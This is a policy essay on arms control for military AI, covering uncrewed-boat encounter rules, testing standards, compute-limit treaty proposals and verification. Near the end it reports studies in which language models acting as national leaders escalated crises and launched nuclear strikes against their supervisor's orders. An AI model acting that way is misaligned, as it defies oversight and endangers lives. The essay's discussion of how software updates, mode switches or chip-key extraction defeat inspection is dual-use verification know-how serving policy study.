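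Rules of this kind suit autonomous craft because they govern behaviour that others can observe. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a rival could check a craft's position, movements, lights and radio broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons, but could not readily tell whether a person was steering, how the craft would respond to an attack, or which state owned it.

Such an encounter happened on 15 June 2026, when a 12-foot uncrewed boat owned by a Californian company came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The destroyer changed course and did not fire. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, point out that a warship's crew cannot be certain who owns such a boat, because neither a flag nor an electronic identity proves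 ownership. They add that destroying a boat with nobody aboard is a much smaller escalation than attacking a crewed ship, so it could become common. On 30 July a Chinese spokesperson warned against dangerous approaches to the country's naval vessels, according to Xinhua's *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels* (2026).

Suppose two armed, uncrewed patrol boats, one American and one Chinese, meet in the same waters at night after bad weather has cut both their satellite links. At 30 knots each, they could close the ten nautical miles between them in ten minutes. The table uses invented distances and programming.

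| Stage | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Days before** | Neither navy knows that the other's boat is coming | Each navy has announced that uncrewed boats will patrol the area |
| **10 miles apart** | Each boat detects an unknown vessel that does not answer its calls | Each boat broadcasts that it is uncrewed and which navy owns it |
| **5 miles apart** | The American boat turns towards the contact to identify it, and the Chinese boat moves to block it | Both boats turn right, as the agreed rule requires |
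| **1 mile apart** | The Chinese boat's software classifies the approach as an attack, and the boat fires | The boats may not come this close or point weapons at each other |
| **If one boat malfunctions** | The other boat cannot tell a fault from an attack | The faulty boat signals a loss of control and stops, and the other stays clear |
| **When the links return** | The US Navy finds its boat missing, assumes that China ordered the attack and sends a destroyer | Officers exchange radar tracks and discuss any close call at their yearly meeting |

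General rules for preventing collisions at sea would apply even without a special agreement, but they were written for ships with crews. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* points out that it is unclear how an uncrewed vessel would keep a look-out or help people in distress.

The 1972 agreement has a similar gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that this would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. New wording could close the gap, but it might not have stopped a pilot who was harassing the drone on purpose.

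In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo opposed a US-China version. He objected that it would cover only navies, although China also uses civilian vessels to harass American ships, and that its prestige could help the Chinese navy win a larger share of the defence budget. The first objection is stronger for uncrewed boats, because private companies also operate them. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered the boat that met the destroyer in June.

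An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that a new accord may be unnecessary because existing US-China understandings contain the mechanisms that made the 1972 agreement work. The two countries signed a maritime consultative agreement in 1998 and rules for air and sea encounters in 2014. Their officers reviewed those rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (People's Daily, 2026). The published account of the meeting does not mention uncrewed craft.

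The officers could add uncrewed craft to the existing rules. CNAS recommends that the United States first declare how its own craft will behave, then negotiate a short addition to the rules with China, and only later seek a fuller agreement. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them. This is one of the few cases where restraint benefits a country whatever its rival does, since a navy loses little by making its own craft more predictable.

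People have put little work into the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed its $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than anyone had before.

### Testing standards that allies share

Allies could also agree on the tests themselves. CNAS suggested international standards for testing military AI that like-minded states could coordinate around. For example, Britain, Japan and the United States might test image recognition software on the same secret set of pictures taken at night and in fog, accept one another's results and report serious failures. This would make accidental attacks on allied troops less likely. The group could later publish its methods so that other countries could use them without seeing the pictures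 or the results.

The allies would have to decide when a system needs retesting. The Pentagon's autonomy directive does not define which model updates are "substantial" enough to require a new check, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would record the state of each system's model and check it repeatedly. A system could lose its approval after an unauthorised learning update. Close allies could probably run such a registry, because they already share secrets, but a rival would have little reason to believe the entries matched the weapons in the field.

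Opening the scheme to rivals would be harder. Hatz discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would make weapons safer without making them more capable. The model is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. He concedes that it is unclear how an AI equivalent would work.

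### Limits on particular uses

Some proposals, such as the drafts of an autonomous weapons treaty, would ban specific uses of AI. Horowitz notes that the commission of experts set up after the first REAIM summit has called for legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. Governments have so far made only political commitments.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested in 2021 that nuclear powers agree not to arm uncrewed bombers, submarines or other reusable craft with nuclear weapons. The ban would prevent countries from losing control of a nuclear-armed craft to a software fault or a hacker with nobody on board to intervene. Countries would give up little, since Horowitz and Scharre knew of none that had deployed such a craft. But the ban would exempt weapons that make a one-way trip, so it would probably not cover Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo. Compliance would also be hard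 to check, because outsiders cannot readily tell whether an uncrewed craft carries a nuclear weapon.

Horowitz argues that governments afraid of losing their nuclear forces in a first strike, such as North Korea or possibly Pakistan, have the most reason to want risky automation, so they may be the least willing to accept limits on it.

### Limits on the most powerful models

The most demanding proposals would restrict the development of advanced AI, both civilian and military. One of the milder versions, "Chips for Peace", appears in Hatz's review. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential supplies, such as chips, from countries that did not join. Critics object that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear regime has done.

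Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They believe superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction if companies built it before anyone knew how to control it. Their draft agreement would postpone it until people know how to control it, potentially for decades.

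The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could produce a more capable model from the same computing power. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

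A rough calculation helps explain the low limit on chips. An H100 running at about half its top speed performs around 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one, which a thousand would reach in 23 days.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The two countries would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions if necessary. The proposal includes stages leading up to the full agreement, so governments would not have to accept all of it at once.

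The proposal's supporters admit that it would have serious drawbacks. People would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. Supporters also accept that the political will does not exist today. The United States has moved in the opposite direction by making an enduring American advantage a goal of NSPM-11. Whether the ban is justified despite its drawbacks depends mainly on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a narrower rule would reduce it enough, has good reason to reject such a broad ban.

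The draft would also not cover much of military AI. Training ResNet-50, a widely used image recognition network, takes a few times 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times fewer than the lower threshold. An army could train software to recognise tanks and stay far below both thresholds.

### What inspectors could check

Limits on computing power are easier to verify than most limits on software, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking these chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Future chips could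 report their own location by timing signals to servers around the world, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Inspectors would need to check how the chips are used as well as how many there are. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. On the assumptions used above, a forbidden training run needs about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 per cent of that total. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 97.4 per cent of the chips' time before inspectors could rule out a violation. At a site with 100,000 chips, the operator would have to account for more than 99.74 per cent. Inspectors could test the operator's records by rerunning samples of the work on computers that both sides trust.

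*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A government could probably evade these until engineers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology but whose effectiveness is uncertain. Satellite images are only a supplement, because they can show a large building and its cooling equipment but not what the computers inside are calculating.

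Many small sites would be harder to monitor than one large one. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips hold slightly more than a single site with 1,000, and developers are getting better at training one model across several places. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside. The chips could then be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

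These methods are much less useful for checking how a weapon attacks.

| Method | Limit on computing power | Rule that a person must approve each attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors** | Can count chips and examine what they run | Can examine a weapon during a visit but not its later settings |
| **Satellites** | Can help find large data centres | Can show where some weapons are but not what controls them |
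| **Chip accounting** | Can reveal missing chips or unexplained computing time | Misses the small chips inside drones |
| **Data-centre monitoring** | Can detect a large training run | Misses small models and updates made on ordinary computers |
| **Whistleblowers and intelligence** | Can expose a hidden site | Can expose an order to attack without approval |

### Why a software update can defeat inspection

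Suppose an inspector reads a drone's code and confirms that it cannot fire without an operator's approval. The next day, the army installs an update that removes this requirement. The camera, chip and explosive are unchanged, so the drone looks the same from outside. A programmer could write the update on a laptop, so monitoring data centres would not reveal it.

An army might not need to update a drone's software to let it attack without an operator's approval. The same software can contain both modes, and a commander can switch between them. Even a perfect record of the software version would not show which mode the drone was using. Observing the attack would not show it either, because an operator might have approved it over a link that outsiders could not detect.

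AI has no equivalent of the physical measurement that inspectors used to check compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

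Engineers might eventually fit weapons with sealed devices that record human approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting devices designed for data centres to military systems, but calls the idea "quite speculative". An army could stop the checks at any moment, but they might still work if both sides wanted them and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. A device that stopped reporting in peacetime would provide an early warning, but in a war, jamming or the need to hide could stop every device from reporting, whether or not anyone was cheating.

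Inspection can also weaken the country that allows it. To prove that a drone needs human approval to attack, an army might have to reveal code that shows how the drone recognises targets, which a rival could use to fool the drone. CNAS notes that China tends to think verification benefits the stronger side and wants mutual trust to come first, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. A less intrusive rule would require armies to record who approved each attack and show those records to investigators after a disputed strike. An army could forge its records, but investigators could compare them with intercepted messages and witnesses' accounts.

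### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that arms control experts do not yet have the tools to deal with military AI. They want AI researchers to take a leading role by defining dangerous capabilities, building tamper-resistant monitoring equipment and studying how rivals could use AI to cooperate.

Fujimoto and Benz draw part of their evidence from experiments in which language models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, researchers found that models could launch nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if armed forces deployed such models today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because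 nobody could verify how the models would behave.

That conclusion is too broad. The experiments tested models in the role of leaders, and governments could agree to keep models out of that role even if they can't predict what the models would decide. Compliance with a rule about distance at sea can also be observed whatever software controls the boat.

Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that computing power may be a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and propose research to test this. If they are right, inspectors could use chip accounting to limit dangerous military systems. Their suggestion may hold for large models that plan campaigns, but it is unlikely to hold for autonomous weapons, which can recognise targets with small models.

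The history of nuclear testing gives their argument some support. From 1976 an international group of scientists in Geneva studied how to detect underground explosions and ran trial exchanges of earthquake data. When governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, they could use a monitoring design scientists had already tried. But the scientists could not make governments want the ban. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

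Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge similar political obstacles. Governments have failed for decades to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and software is even easier to hide than pathogens. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Both countries had long known how to count each other's missiles, and better technology would not have resolved their disputes.

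AI researchers are better placed to lead the technical work than the diplomacy. They could try to develop a way to prove that a person approved an attack without revealing how the weapon finds its targets, a problem diplomats cannot solve. They would need governments to give them access to realistic military systems, which armed forces usually classify, and permission to compare results with scientists in rival countries.
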